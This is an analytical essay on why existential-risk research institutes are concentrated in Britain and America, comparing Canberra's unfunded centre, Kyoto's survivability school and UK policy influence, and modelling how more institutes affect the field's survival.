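Douglas wanted the centre to campaign as well as do research, with public seminars and a strong media presence, which may have made it harder to fund. In arguing for it, he criticised Australia's cuts to foreign aid, its attitude to refugees and its climate policies, for which he blamed the main political parties. A government was unlikely to pay for a centre promoted in this way. Before the Emeritus Faculty debated the idea, he wrote on the Australian policy website Pearls and Irritations that funding would "certainly not come from the current government".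 He also thought the university was unlikely to act without pressure from the community.

Butler named as possible funders the Wellcome Trust, the Rockefeller Foundation, the Australian Research Council and entrepreneurs such as Elon Musk, who had paid for the Future of Life Institute's AI grants two years before. He did not mention Open Philanthropy, which funded Bostrom's institute that year. It might not have been interested anyway, because Cribb's list is mostly environmental problems and puts AI under the same heading as every other dangerous new technology.

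### From a university centre to a national commission

The plan for a centre changed within about three months. The Emeritus Faculty debated it over lunch on 3 May, and on 27 June Douglas chaired a three-hour meeting of 37 academics and students. According to ANU Emeritus Faculty's *Chair's Report to the 2017 Annual General Meeting* (2017), they decided that work on these threats was fragmented and badly coordinated everywhere, so Australia needed a national agency to coordinate it, and the university's role would be to argue for one.

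ANU Emeritus Faculty's *Pathways past the precipice* (2017) lists the group's other ideas for ANU, which were to review its existing teaching and research on existential threats, offer courses that crossed disciplines, and set up "synthesis facilities" to combine research from different fields. Brian Schmidt, the vice-chancellor, replied that Oxford and Cambridge were taking the subject "very seriously" and that ANU could make an important contribution. Schmidt, the Nobel laureate who later suggested the Chicago assembly on nuclear war with Daniel Holz, appointed a working group under John Hewson, an economist and former Liberal Party leader, to take the recommendations forward.

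ANU does not seem to have formally rejected the centre. The centre's supporters had moved on to something larger. It was also a bad year to ask a university for $2 million, because the government wanted to save $2.8 billion on higher education. Universities Australia, which represents the universities, warned that one part of the government's bill would cut their basic funding by about $330 million a year by 2021.

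The new plan was for a Commission on Global Futures with an independent board. It would warn Australians about the threats, hold public discussions around the country and develop policies. In *Time for Australia to lead in building a safer future*, Douglas wanted government, business and the community to share the cost equally. The commission was much harder to arrange than a centre because it needed money from all three, including a government from which Douglas had expected nothing. One university and a few grants could have supported a centre.

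Australia had tried something similar before. Alafaci's *Commission for the Future* describes a government agency that opened in 1985 and studied subjects including the greenhouse effect, biotechnology and the problems of young people. Although it had official status, critics attacked it throughout its life, and its budget shrank year after year until it closed in 1998.

The new body finally opened at the end of 2019 as the Commission for the Human Future, with Hewson as chair. ANU's *Ten threats to humanity's survival identified in Australian report calling for action* called it an organisation of researchers and citizens, which is very different from a national agency. The commission held its first roundtable in February 2020, as COVID-19 was spreading, and published the results in March.

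*Our Survival As A Species Requires Urgent Action* (Hunter and Hewson, 2021) reported that the commission had since published a report on food and a guide to food policy, with a climate report to follow. The commission concentrated on dangers that people can reduce by changing their behaviour, so it presumably did not cover volcanoes. Arnagretta Hunter, a hospital specialist who also taught at ANU's medical school, became the university's first Fellow for the Human Future. The original plan was for nine staff and five students, and this fellowship seems to be the closest ANU has come to it.

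Hewson now chairs the Council for the Human Future, which describes itself as a not-for-profit alliance of scientists and concerned citizens. It appears to have succeeded the commission. The Canberra Times' *Is it too much to ask to spend some time on long-term human survival* introduced it as a new body, but it has the same chair and several of the same people as the commission, and lists almost the same ten threats.

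Its members are campaigning for an Earth System Treaty. According to Pearls and Irritations' *Australia, bravery and the case for an Earth System Treaty*, countries that signed would make binding commitments to reduce the pressure people put on the planet, create institutions to monitor and enforce environmental limits, and bring climate, health, security and development policy into one framework. Hewson wants Prime Minister Anthony Albanese to propose the treaty to the world, much as an earlier Labor government helped establish the United Nations.

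The treaty follows from the group's belief that the ten threats are connected and that people must solve them together, "in ways that make none of them worse". The warning against making other threats worse is sensible, and Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute gives a similar one. But it does not follow that countries have to solve everything at once. Butler credited warnings from Albert Einstein, Carl Sagan and others with helping to end atmospheric nuclear tests and reduce nuclear arsenals. The treaties that did this each dealt with one kind of danger. A single treaty on climate, health and security would need countries to agree on subjects that they have struggled to settle separately.

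### Kyoto's school of human survivability

In November 2011, Japan's education ministry adopted a proposal from Kyoto University under a national scheme for training leaders. Kawai (2015), in *Message from Dean*, explained that the university formed the Graduate School of Advanced Integrated Studies in Human Survivability to carry out this programme. The school had government funding before its first students enrolled in October 2012, and it formally opened in April 2013. By the end of 2014 it had its own building and two residential colleges, according to Kyoto University's *History* (2023).

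The scheme was meant to produce leaders for business, government and international organisations, and this shaped the teaching. Kyoto University's *臨時監査「教育」の監査報告書*, an internal audit, noted that the school employed people with long experience outside universities as well as researchers. The school also brought in executives and civil servants.

The doctorate takes five years. Students in Japanese graduate schools normally join one professor's laboratory and work on a related topic. Students at this school can propose their own problem and work with professors from several fields, according to Kyoto University's *Philosophy of Integrated Studies in Human Survivability*. From the third year they choose between a course that emphasises research and one that emphasises practical projects and training in Japan and abroad. The school calls some of this training *musha shugyo*, after the journeys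 samurai made to test their skills.

In *Human Survivability Studies*, Kawai and Oshima set out the ideas behind the school. They argue that scholars have usually treated human history as a story of progress, and now also "need to consider the problem of human extinction". In their view, researchers should study how species, states and civilisations disappeared, and use that knowledge to help humanity survive.

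Kawai and Oshima's main example of why one discipline is not enough is the earthquake, tsunami and nuclear accident of 2011. Japan and the surrounding region have dozens of earthquakes a day, most too weak to feel, but a very large one may come only once in 100 to 1,000 years. Earth scientists can describe this pattern, but they cannot decide by themselves how much protection a town should build against a disaster that may not happen for centuries. Kawai and Oshima want engineers, economists, lawyers and local residents to take part in that decision.

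The Japanese example is a good one for existential-risk researchers, who also have to plan for rare and extreme events. But Japan can estimate the danger from records of earlier great earthquakes, and no comparable records exist for engineered pandemics or advanced AI.

Kawai and Oshima also recommend "back-casting", in which planners describe the future they want and then work backwards to the steps that would bring it about. If a coastal town wants nobody to die in its next great tsunami, planners might conclude that all homes must be on high ground in 30 years, so builders would have to stop using the low ground now. Kawai and Oshima admit that scientists seldom use the method, because it is hard to specify a desirable future precisely. Back-casting also doesn't show which danger is most likely, so a government with a limited budget would still need forecasts based on present trends.

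Their subject closely resembles sustainability studies, but they distinguish it by their willingness to change existing institutions as well as maintain them. It covers a very wide range of problems, including war, terrorism, disease, food and energy, along with poverty, access to education, Japan's ageing population and its emptying mountain villages. They defend including the local problems because other parts of the world may face them later.

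This breadth troubled the outside experts who assessed the programme midway through its grant. The Japan Society for the Promotion of Science's *「博士課程教育リーディングプログラム」中間評価結果* rated the work below plan overall. The reviewers praised the students' progress but found the definition of human survivability too abstract. They told the university's leaders to think harder about the definition and the school's relationship to Kyoto's existing graduate schools.

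The final assessment, JSPS's *博士課程教育リーディングプログラム 事後評価結果*, was more favourable and found that the programme had achieved its purpose. The reviewers were impressed by what students gained from working abroad, and by graduates who had worked with international organisations or started companies. But they were judging how well the programme trained leaders, and did not assess whether the school's research had made any catastrophe less likely.

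The school survived the end of ministry support with the 2017 financial year, and was still holding its annual international symposium in 2023. In October 2025 Kyoto University announced a conference on space, AI and human survivability. Kyoto University's *思修館の集い* (2026) invited the school's supporters to hear six students present their work that January. A staff member was also due to speak about using joint research with companies to train doctoral students who already have jobs.

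Student fees alone cannot keep the school open. It had 33 international students in 2025 and charged 535,800 yen a year, according to JPSS (2025), a guide for foreign students. If all 33 paid in full, they would bring in less than 18 million yen, a small part of what it must cost to employ ten professors and associate professors. Japanese students' fees add to this, but the university must be paying for much of the school from other money.

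### Whether Asia has an existential-risk institute

Sundaram and Mani list Kyoto's school and Peking University's Centre for Philosophy and the Future of Humanity as mainly dedicated to existential and global catastrophic risks, but they write in their main text that Asia has no such institution.

The main text is more accurate about Kyoto. The school names human extinction as a problem, and its website refers to threats to "the survival of humankind". But its examples of those threats include economic inequality and falling birth rates, which would not count under Sundaram and Mani's own narrow definition of existential risk.

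The staff's specialities give the same impression. Kyoto University lists ten people, none of whom gives existential or global catastrophic risk as a field. An epidemiologist of infectious diseases, an expert on AI and networks, and an earth and planetary scientist could contribute to the study of existential risk. The other seven include specialists in finance, green chemistry, energy economics and Buddhist studies.

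Kyoto's school is therefore better described as related to existential risk studies than as an Asian version of Cambridge's centre. It may still do relevant work that the field's researchers overlook, because literature searches that rely on the field's own terms could easily miss a paper on "human survivability".

The evidence about Peking is much weaker. Sundaram and Mani list the centre but do not describe its staff, funding or research. A philosophy centre might use the words "future of humanity", which also appeared in the name of Bostrom's institute, for work on technology and human nature that has little to do with extinction. The listing does not establish that China has an institute devoted to existential risk.

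### Bodies in Europe, Latin America and Africa

Germany's Centre for Apocalyptic and Post-Apocalyptic Studies belongs to Heidelberg University, although Sundaram and Mani list it at Hamburg. The mistake probably comes from its full name, which begins "Käte Hamburger", after a German literary scholar. Scholars there use the humanities to study how people have imagined the end of the world and what happens to societies afterwards. Their work could help explain how survivors of a nuclear war would behave, which matters to anyone who assumes that people will share food or rebuild, though it cannot estimate the chance of such a war.

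Other European bodies on the list, like some of the American centres, work mainly on related subjects. The Stockholm Resilience Centre, for example, studies the environment. It developed the idea of planetary boundaries, limits on the natural processes that keep the Earth stable, and existential-risk researchers have borrowed the idea to ask whether civilisation has similar boundaries.

Riesgos Catastróficos Globales ("global catastrophic risks" in Spanish) is closer to the field. Sundaram and Mani describe it as a think tank that looks particularly at Latin American perspectives, and as part of a recent effort to make the field more diverse. They class it as independent, so it probably depends on donors, as ALLFED does. Its inclusion in their list does not reliably show that it is still active.

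The list is also unclear about Africa. It includes the African Centre for Disaster Studies, although the main text says that no institution on the continent focuses explicitly on the subject. Both may be correct in this case, since a disaster centre need not study global catastrophes. The list omits the ILINA Program in Kenya, which has African roots but received its 2025 grant from Jaan Tallinn, one of the field's usual donors, through an American organisation.

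One of the newest institutes, the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, has a Canadian co-founder but will be in the United States. Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, announced it in September 2026 and will be its scientific director. He had won the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, two months earlier. Be Giant's *Canada's star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence* reported that the institute will be in the San Francisco Bay Area, close to large AI companies and many other safety organisations.

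Tsimerman believes that nobody yet has the right ideas for making a superintelligent machine safe, and that mathematicians are used to working on problems like this. They would study the numbers inside a neural network to find out what it has learned and how it makes decisions. The institute will have no host university, but it will run seminars and working groups like those of a mathematics department. Its first full research term begins in January 2027. Its members will sometimes publish ideas as lecture notes or blog posts without waiting for peer review, so that other researchers can use good ideas sooner, though this removes one check on mistakes.

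California makes sense as a location for the institute, which needs to recruit people and talk to companies. But it means that a prominent Canadian who decided to work on existential risk has added another institute to the United States. Founders from other countries may also be drawn there, especially if they work on AI.

### Why Kyoto's school lasted and Canberra's centre never opened

Kyoto's planners began preparing in October 2010, won a grant from the ministry a year later and then opened the school in 2013. By the time the grant ended, the school had buildings, professors and students partway through five-year degrees. Closing it would have been far more awkward than letting a few research contracts run out, as Oxford did with Bostrom's institute.

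Douglas and Cribb had a budget but nobody to fund it. They led the campaign from an association of mostly retired academics, which could hold a debate and write to the vice-chancellor but could not create posts or admit students. They asked for a national commission, which no vice-chancellor could provide. Schmidt was sympathetic, and a working group was an easy way to respond. They might have gained more from him by asking for one small thing within his power, such as two lectureships or a master's course.

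Kyoto's school also had a purpose that people could support without worrying about extinction. The ministry wanted leaders, and students wanted a doctorate useful for work in business or government. Cambridge's centre has similarly added a degree whose graduates can find jobs in finance and the civil service. But Kyoto's support came with a subject so broad that the school's own reviewers had trouble defining it. A founder who copied the school might end up with a secure institute that does little work on existential risk.

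Australia's first Commission for the Future closed despite having state support. Kyoto's school may have survived because it belonged to a university that could keep it when the ministry stopped paying, whereas the Australian commission was a government agency and depended on ministers throughout. But Japan and Australia differ in many other ways, and two cases are too few to show which difference mattered most.

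Volunteers in Hewson's group have kept the Australian campaign going since 2017 under several names, and they can continue for as long as they are willing to write articles and hold meetings. But they have not built a research staff or trained doctoral students, which were the main things the $2 million was meant to fund.

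## What institutes in more countries would know and whom they would reach

If the Canberra centre had opened, young Australians could have begun a career in existential risk without leaving the country, and ministers could have consulted researchers nearby. The field would also have gained a group that took chemical pollution as seriously as AI. People who want institutes in more countries usually hope for some mix of easier entry to the field, access to government and a wider range of judgement.

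### Starting a career outside Britain and America

Jehn and colleagues argue that having so few existential-risk institutes helps researchers find one another but makes it hard for people outside the United States and Britain to enter the field. They counted papers but did not measure this difficulty, and a country may produce few papers because its researchers cannot find posts, have moved to Cambridge, or study the same dangers under another name.

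Authors in Germany, Australia and Canada write a good deal about existential risk, apparently without any institute as devoted to it as Cambridge's. All three countries are rich, which suggests that ordinary research money and strong universities matter at least as much as a specialised institute.

Helping people join existing institutes may also be cheaper than founding new ones. Cambridge's first master's class had students from 14 countries, and Denkenberger works in New Zealand. The Canberra centre's yearly budget of $2 million, even if in Australian dollars, would pay for more than 150 summer stipends at Stanford's rate, though someone would still have to supervise the students.

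But a stipend does not lead to a research career unless a job follows. A student from Nairobi or Lima who spends ten weeks studying nuclear winter and then goes home may find that no university there will hire anyone to continue the work. The student can then emigrate, change subject or volunteer for ALLFED.

The argument about entry into the field therefore supports permanent posts in more countries better than it supports institutes. Two lectureships in an existing department would give a country's students someone to learn from, at a fraction of the cost of a centre with its own administrators. Jehn and colleagues recommend regional research hubs, but they also recommend funding individual researchers outside the main countries and studying why the field is so uniform. The study should probably come first, because people who give up over visas need different help from people who have never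 heard of the subject.

### *Future Proof* and the British government

Access to government is harder to provide from abroad. National governments hold most of the powers that matter in a catastrophe, even when an international body leads the response. Sundaram and Mani describe how this works in a pandemic. The World Health Organization can declare an international emergency, but its recommendations to governments are not binding. Its binding health regulations require countries to prepare, but nobody enforces that requirement, and many countries have only partly applied the regulations. Anyone who wants a country to improve its pandemic plans has to persuade that country's government.

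The existing institutes have had their clearest results at home, from Cambridge's parliamentary group to Johns Hopkins's influence on American hospital grants.

*Future Proof* (Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther, 2021) was one of the field's most detailed attempts to change a government's policy. Ord, Mercer, Dannreuther and eight co-authors came from Bostrom's institute, Cambridge's centre and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank on extreme risks. Angus Mercer and Sophie Dannreuther, who ran the think tank, had both worked in government. *Future Proof* concentrated on biosecurity and AI because policymakers already gave more attention to climate change and nuclear security.

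Their 19 proposals included screening all orders for synthetic DNA and keeping AI out of the systems that control nuclear weapons. The most expensive was £35 million a year for computing power that AI safety researchers could use free of charge. The proposals with a yearly price add up to £53.4 million. COVID-19 cost Britain more than £300 billion in 2020 alone, so the break-even point is:

£53.4 million ÷ £300 billion ≈ 1 in 5,600

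The whole package would pay for itself if it cut the yearly chance of another loss that size by more than 1 in 5,600. That is a small reduction, but even a cheap package might not achieve it.

Ord's *Proposal for a New 'Three Lines of Defence' Approach* (2021) is the main proposal for how government should be organised to handle risk. It separates the people who manage a risk from those who oversee them, and both from those who check independently that the system works, because a department could otherwise end up assessing its own work. For example, the health department might write a pandemic plan, a Chief Risk Officer's staff would challenge it, and an outside body would audit the result.

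The government acted on several of the same subjects over the next two years:

| Proposal | What the government did | Other likely causes |
|---|---|---|
| Improve the national assessment of extreme risks | Looked five years ahead for some risks instead of two | A Lords committee and an engineers' review |
| Appoint a Chief Risk Officer and adopt the three lines | Appointed a head of resilience, without adopting the model | Several other bodies had asked for a Chief Risk Officer |
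| Make one body responsible for preparing for all biological threats | Published a new biosecurity strategy in 2023 | COVID-19, and a review that ministers had already planned |
| Track progress in AI research | Promised in September 2021 to assess long-term AI risks | Ministers were already preparing an AI strategy |

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience's *Response to the UK Government's National Resilience Framework* welcomed the longer horizon of five years but wanted 15 to 25 years for slow-building catastrophic and existential risks. It also regretted that the December 2022 framework did not mention a Chief Risk Officer. Ministers had earlier worried that such a post might weaken the accountability of the people who manage each risk. This concern is reasonable, since a department may take less care if it thinks somebody else is responsible.

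### How much credit the authors deserve

Founders Pledge's *Centre for Long-Term Resilience* credits the think tank of that name with contributing to the longer horizon, the biosecurity strategy and the Ministry of Defence's AI strategy. Founders Pledge was recommending the think tank to donors, so it had a reason to be generous with credit.

By the government's account, outsiders had much less influence. According to the Cabinet Office's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022), officials had "identified separately" many of the improvements that the House of Lords committee recommended. Several hundred people contributed to the review of the national risk assessment, and the Royal Academy of Engineering's *National Security Risk Assessment Methodology Review* examined the assessment's methods at the government's request. The Government Actuary's Department's *Should the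 UK have a Chief Risk Officer?* (2022) noted several recent calls for that post. Officials have an interest in saying they had the ideas first, but the timing partly supports them. In March 2021, three months before *Future Proof*, the government promised a resilience strategy that would cover unlikely catastrophes.

The institutes may have had more influence through the Lords committee. Two of its members, Martin Rees and Des Browne, had ties to Cambridge's centre and had also endorsed *Future Proof*. In *Written evidence (RSK0033)*, Ord also proposed that the committee's members press for new government units on extreme risks. In January 2023 the minister Lucy Neville-Rolfe told the Lords that Rees had "fathered—or perhaps grandfathered" the committee's report, according to Hansard's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report)* (2023). She called the report influential and said it and the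 engineers' review had informed changes to the risk assessment. But she confirmed that the government would not set up the independent office the committee had wanted.

The field's thinking shows most clearly in the AI strategy of September 2021. *Reconfiguring Resilience for Existential Risk* (Maas, Cooke and colleagues, 2021) quotes the strategy's promise to take seriously the long-term risk of "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence". Few people outside the field used that phrase at the time, so the idea probably came from the field, though not necessarily from *Future Proof*.

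The institutes seem to have helped make extreme risks a respectable subject in Whitehall and to have influenced some details of the government's new strategies. COVID-19 better explains why the government wanted them at all.

Access to ministers in this case depended on local knowledge and connections. Foreign researchers could have worked out the science of DNA screening just as well, but they would have been much less likely to know which spending review was coming or to have a co-founder in the House of Lords. The think tank that took the proposals to ministers had only nine staff in 2023, but it could draw on scientists at Oxford and Cambridge. A similar team in another capital could also use research from those universities, but it would need people whom local officials trusted.

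### The American law and New Zealand's questions

The United States went further than Britain in one respect, although it had no general institute the size of Cambridge's. Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in 2022, when GCRI and Chicago's laboratory were still very small. According to Sundaram and Mani, the law requires national disaster planning to take account of risks severe enough to destroy critical infrastructure or cause "significant harm to human civilization".

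RAND carried out the resulting assessment and published it in 2024. It covered AI, asteroids and comets, sudden and severe climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes. Jehn and colleagues report that it looked 30 years ahead, whereas Neville-Rolfe accepted that Britain focused mainly on the next five.

It is unclear who persuaded Congress to pass the law. The American centres on pandemics and AI were large and well connected by then, and COVID-19 had made the subject urgent there too. The American case does show that a government can commission an assessment of many hazards from a research organisation that does not specialise in existential risk. Few countries have an organisation like RAND, but a government without one could hire foreign analysts or start from RAND's published findings.

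A foreign assessment can describe a hazard but may leave out what a particular country most needs to know. New Zealand exports food and is far from the likely targets in a nuclear war, but its farmers need fuel and machinery from abroad. Its planners have to work out which farms and lorries would get the remaining diesel if ships stopped coming, a question that a British or American institute has little reason to study.

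Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson study such risks from New Zealand. They argue, in work that Jehn and colleagues summarise, that countries should include global catastrophes in their national risk assessments, look further ahead and consult the public and outside experts more openly. They also found that the usual charts can hide how much worse some disasters are than others. For example, if the top category for harm is "more than 1,000 deaths", a flood that kills 2,000 people and a war that kills half the population appear in the same row.

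Boyd and Wilson's work is evidence both for and against founding an institute. They have asked questions that large foreign institutes neglected, and they did so in New Zealand, which has none of the 18 university bodies on Sundaram and Mani's list. Two people in ordinary research posts can evidently do a good deal, but it is unclear whether they can keep officials' attention for decades.

They also point to a limit on what national governments will pay for. In a 2020 paper, they called reducing global catastrophic risk a global public good, meaning that every country benefits no matter who pays. New Zealand has about 5 million of the world's 8 billion people, so if its government counted only its own citizens, it would count about 1 in 1,600 of the lives saved by preventing a pandemic that would strike all countries equally. The government has a much stronger reason to store fuel, because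 its own people would get nearly all the benefit. New institutes in small countries are therefore more likely to help those countries survive a catastrophe than to prevent one.

The balance is different in a country whose government could cause or stop a global disaster. An institute that gained the trust of officials in India, Pakistan, Russia or China might help prevent a nuclear war, which an institute advising New Zealand could not do. But such governments may be less willing to let researchers criticise them, and an institute that cannot publish unwelcome findings loses much of its value.

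Researchers can sometimes reach governments from abroad, as ALLFED has, though in Japan it relied on a local university. Respondents to a 2021 British consultation also often named the United States, Australia, New Zealand, Sweden and Japan as countries to learn from. These examples weaken the argument that countries need their own institutes to reach officials, but each country still needs a few people who know both the hazards and the officials. Much of the underlying research can come from elsewhere.

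### Whose judgement the field relies on

Better access is useful only if the advice is good. In *Democratising Risk*, first circulated in 2021, Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue that a single outlook, which they call the "techno-utopian approach", has dominated existential risk studies and could lead the field to recommend harmful remedies. They trace this outlook to transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. Total utilitarianism judges an outcome by its total well-being, so adding happy people makes it better. Strong longtermism holds that in some situations people ought to choose whatever will probably be best for the far future.

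Together these beliefs can make a tiny change in risk outweigh almost anything else. In 2007 Jason Matheny gave 10¹⁶ as a low estimate of how many people might still live if humanity stayed on Earth. Lowering the chance of losing them all by one in a million would then be worth:

10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10¹⁰ lives

That is 10 billion, more than the number of people now alive. Someone who trusted this calculation could justify terrible sacrifices for a gain that nobody could check.

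Cremer and Kemp also object to what the approach counts as a catastrophe. In 2013 Bostrom included permanent failure to reach "technological maturity", roughly the greatest possible control over nature. A fair and sustainable society that lasted a billion years without major new technology would then be in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp expect most people to find this strange, and they are probably right.

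Cremer and Kemp's evidence about public opinion is thin, as they partly admit. In one survey, fewer than a quarter of philosophers were consequentialists, the wider group to which utilitarians belong, which shows that philosophers disagree. In 2007, 90 per cent of the 760 respondents to a survey of a transhumanist association were men. Because these surveys covered only philosophers and members of one association, they do not show what most people want from the far future. Cremer and Kemp call for more surveys to find out.

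### When the remedy is the danger

"Response risk" is the danger that a measure meant to prevent a catastrophe will itself cause harm, perhaps even another catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp's main example is Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" of 2019. Bostrom supposed that someone might invent a technology that let almost anyone destroy civilisation, such as an easily made nuclear weapon. Stopping every attempt could require constant surveillance of everyone on Earth. In one version, people would wear cameras and microphones, and officials who saw something suspicious could send police or drones. Bostrom's argument for surveillance applies only if the world faces such a technology, which may never happen. Cremer and Kemp worry that an aspiring dictator could cite the argument to justify surveillance anyway.

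Governments have often used real dangers to extend their powers. The United States passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of September 2001, and the threat of sudden nuclear war led it to give the president sole authority to launch its nuclear weapons. Cremer and Kemp also cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died where the constitution gave the executive more emergency powers, even after the researchers allowed for the size of the disaster. Countries with such constitutions may differ in other ways, so the study weakens the assumption that emergency powers save lives but does not prove that they cause deaths.

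Cremer and Kemp criticise *Future Proof* on similar grounds. They think *Future Proof* accepted that advanced AI was coming and recommended research to make the technology safe, when it could have considered a moratorium or proposed asking citizens what they wanted. They are right about what the proposals left out. But treating the proposals as support for building dangerous machines is an exaggeration, because the money was for safety research and *Future Proof* also recommended that the government track AI's progress and keep AI away from nuclear weapons.

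In 2022 Lalitha Sundaram, Matthijs Maas and SJ Beard listed seven problems that the field would have to solve before it could contribute fully to protecting humanity. According to Jehn and colleagues, the 2022 paper built on earlier complaints that researchers often use poor methods to estimate the probability of catastrophe, and discussed the consequences of concentrating the field in so few organisations.

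Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, examined the political scientist Nathan Sears's proposal to treat humanity's survival as a security goal, as governments treat the survival of the nation. Leaders who convince people that the nation is in mortal danger can take measures those people would otherwise refuse. Hobson and Corry ask who would have the right to do this on behalf of all humanity. They fear that "a global security elite" would act for the most powerful countries while claiming to protect everyone. They also point out that empires have committed violence in the name of civilisation. Their short conceptual essay gives no case in which existential-risk research has had this effect, so it is better read as a warning than as a finding.

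### How longtermists answer

Cremer and Kemp report several replies from the writers they criticise. Ord argues that people do not have to be utilitarians to care about existential risk, because they may have duties to other generations or want humanity to show good character as a civilisation. He leaves open what humanity's potential is. He would first reduce the danger to a low level, then let people decide together, in a "Long Reflection", what sort of future they want.

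This only partly answers the charge that everyone must accept one vision of the future. People have to decide which dangers to reduce before the reflection begins, and some of those decisions depend on values. Someone who cares mainly about liberty may fear global surveillance more than the weapons it is meant to stop. The reply works best for extinction, which people with very different values want to avoid.

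Longtermists also reply that halting technology is usually impossible or would do great harm. Bostrom and others prefer to develop protective technologies before dangerous ones. Cremer and Kemp doubt that anyone can predict which inventions will be safe, and point out that countries have given up technologies before. For example, after the United States tried to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War, a 1976 treaty banned the military use of weather modification. Research into it seems to have declined. But weather modification was probably an easy weapon to give up. AI brings its developers money and military advantages, so a ban would be much harder to agree on and enforce.

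Ord rightly warns that without further technology, natural hazards would destroy humanity in the very long run. But he, Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall estimated from fossils that the yearly risk of natural extinction was probably below 1 in 87,000. At that rate humanity would last at least 87,000 years on average, which leaves plenty of time to build defences against asteroids without rushing other technology.

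### Whether new institutes would think differently

Cremer and Kemp want a more varied field partly because of a mathematical model by Lu Hong and Scott Page. In the model, a diverse group solves problems more accurately than a less diverse one, even if each member of the diverse group is less accurate. This supports including people who would notice different ways a food system could fail. It helps less with disputes over which future is worth having, because the group may not agree on what a correct answer would be.

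An institute in a new country would not necessarily bring new ideas. Cremer and Kemp list nine ways in which the field is too uniform, including class, ideology and profession as well as nationality. If an institute in Nairobi hired people trained at Oxford and sought money from Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, it would have good reasons to choose subjects those funders already favour. Even the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which works closely with the British government, has relied on such money. Open Philanthropy's *The Centre for Long-Term Resilience* records a grant of £4 million over three years and an offer to match up to £3 million from other donors. It lists the grant under AI and biosecurity, the two hazards on which *Future Proof* concentrated.

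Still, shared donors have not made everyone agree. Tallinn co-founded Cambridge's centre, where Kemp and Hobson have worked. The Global Priorities Institute, which Open Philanthropy helped fund, published work for and against longtermism. In 2021 Maas and colleagues, writing for Cambridge's centre, urged the British government to use citizens' assemblies when it decides which risks to reduce, and to consider global justice. Cremer and Kemp made similar recommendations. Donors seem to influence which subjects grow more than what each researcher concludes.

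Groups that began outside this network have differed more in their choice of subject. The Canberra campaigners and Kyoto's school both took on a much wider range of problems. It is hard to tell whether funding, staff training or country explains this, because all three differed at once.

Someone could test fairly cheaply whether researchers from different countries would give different advice. Researchers from Cambridge, Kyoto and several countries without an institute could each advise on the same imaginary crisis, such as an AI system that helps people make pathogens. If they recommended much the same measures, the case for new institutes would have to rest on access and jobs. If their recommendations differed, the organisers could check whether the differences were related to nationality, discipline or source of funding.

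Local institutes have an advantage over visiting experts in running citizens' assemblies, which need organisers who speak the participants' language and whom the participants have some reason to trust. Officials are also more likely to listen to an assembly if its participants are their own voters. But an institute that depends on its government for money may be reluctant to question that government's emergency powers. A mixture of public, university and private funding would make it easier to question the government, though a new institute in a poor country may not be able to choose its funders.

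## What a larger number of institutes does to the field's survival and safety

A new institute can be useful even if its researchers give the same advice as everyone else, because they could continue the work if Cambridge's centre or Chicago's laboratory closed. But new institutes compete for the few available researchers and donors, and each one might publish something dangerous. These effects depend more on how many institutes there are, and how separate they are, than on which countries they are in.

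### Insurance against closure

Suppose each institute has a chance *q* of closing within ten years for reasons of its own, such as a quarrel with its university. Suppose there is also a chance *c* of a shock that closes all of them, such as the loss of a donor they share. With *n* institutes:

chance that none survives = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *q*ⁿ

The table uses *q* = 0.4. The numbers are illustrative, because nobody can estimate these chances from a handful of young institutes.

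| Number of institutes | None survives if *c* is 10% | None survives if *c* is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% | 43% |
| 2 | 24% | 20% |
| 3 | 16% | 11% |
| 6 | 10% | 5% |
| 12 | 10% | 5% |

The first few extra institutes make the field much more likely to survive, but going from six to twelve adds almost nothing. Halving the risk that institutes share halves the chance of losing them all. A donor who already supports several institutes would therefore protect the field better by helping them find other funders than by founding another. Institutes can also share a host. Both Oxford institutes belonged to the Faculty of Philosophy and closed about 15 months apart, though no link between the closures has been established.

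Sharing a donor has an advantage too, since it raises the chance that two institutes both survive. *Putting all eggs in one basket* (2024) proves a general result about linked failures, and one of its examples is a country that attacks two enemy networks without knowing which sites each depends on. If it fires its weapons jointly at more of the sites, it is more likely to disable both networks, but also more likely to disable neither. Similarly, if two institutes each have a 46 per cent chance of closing and their fates are unconnected, both close 21 per cent of the time and both survive 29 per cent of the time. With the shared shock in the table, those figures rise to 24 and 32 per cent.

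A generous donor may also make each institute safer in ordinary years. Suppose separate funding removed the common shock but raised each institute's chance of closing from 40 to 50 per cent. The chance of two institutes both closing would be 25 per cent, almost the same as with the shared donor. The chance of six all closing would be under 2 per cent, compared with 10 per cent with the shared donor. A shared donor is therefore a reasonable way to start the first two institutes, but the case for separate money becomes stronger as the number grows.

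In the model, an institute is either open or closed, regardless of how much work it can do. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *The Origin and Implications of the COVID-19 Pandemic* surveyed experts around the world, and the institute needed a partner, Nemesys Insights, to run the survey. The institute is still open, but it has only one core member left and could hardly take over the work of a larger one.

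The field could also outlast its institutes. Sandberg writes that Bostrom's institute had "great fitness in propagating successors", although many of the organisations it inspired have different goals. Researchers in ordinary university departments would keep writing about pandemics and nuclear winter if the institutes closed, but the work that no department is responsible for, such as comparing the dangers with one another, would disappear.

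### Knowledge after a nuclear war

A nuclear war between the United States and Russia would threaten most of the institutes at once, even if they had separate donors, because most are in Britain or America, which would probably both be attacked. A new institute in Australia, New Zealand or Argentina would add protection that another in California would not. Australia might also be better able than most countries to keep a university running, since it was the only major wheat exporter left in Jehn and colleagues' trade model.

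But much of the knowledge is easy to copy without founding a new institute. A government could keep printed instructions for moving crops, making protein and running generators on wood gas, in case computers and power grids failed. This would cost far less than an institute.

An institute would add people who could adapt the instructions to local soils and machinery and explain them to ministers. The government would need to know these people already, because it would have no time to look for experts after the war. Their salaries would also have to come from somewhere other than American donors, whose money might be worthless by then. A few permanent posts at a local university or disaster agency would meet both needs.

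This argument applies mainly to research on food, health and recovery. Work on making advanced AI safe would be of little immediate use to a country that could no longer import computer chips. It might matter again decades later, but a library could preserve it until then.

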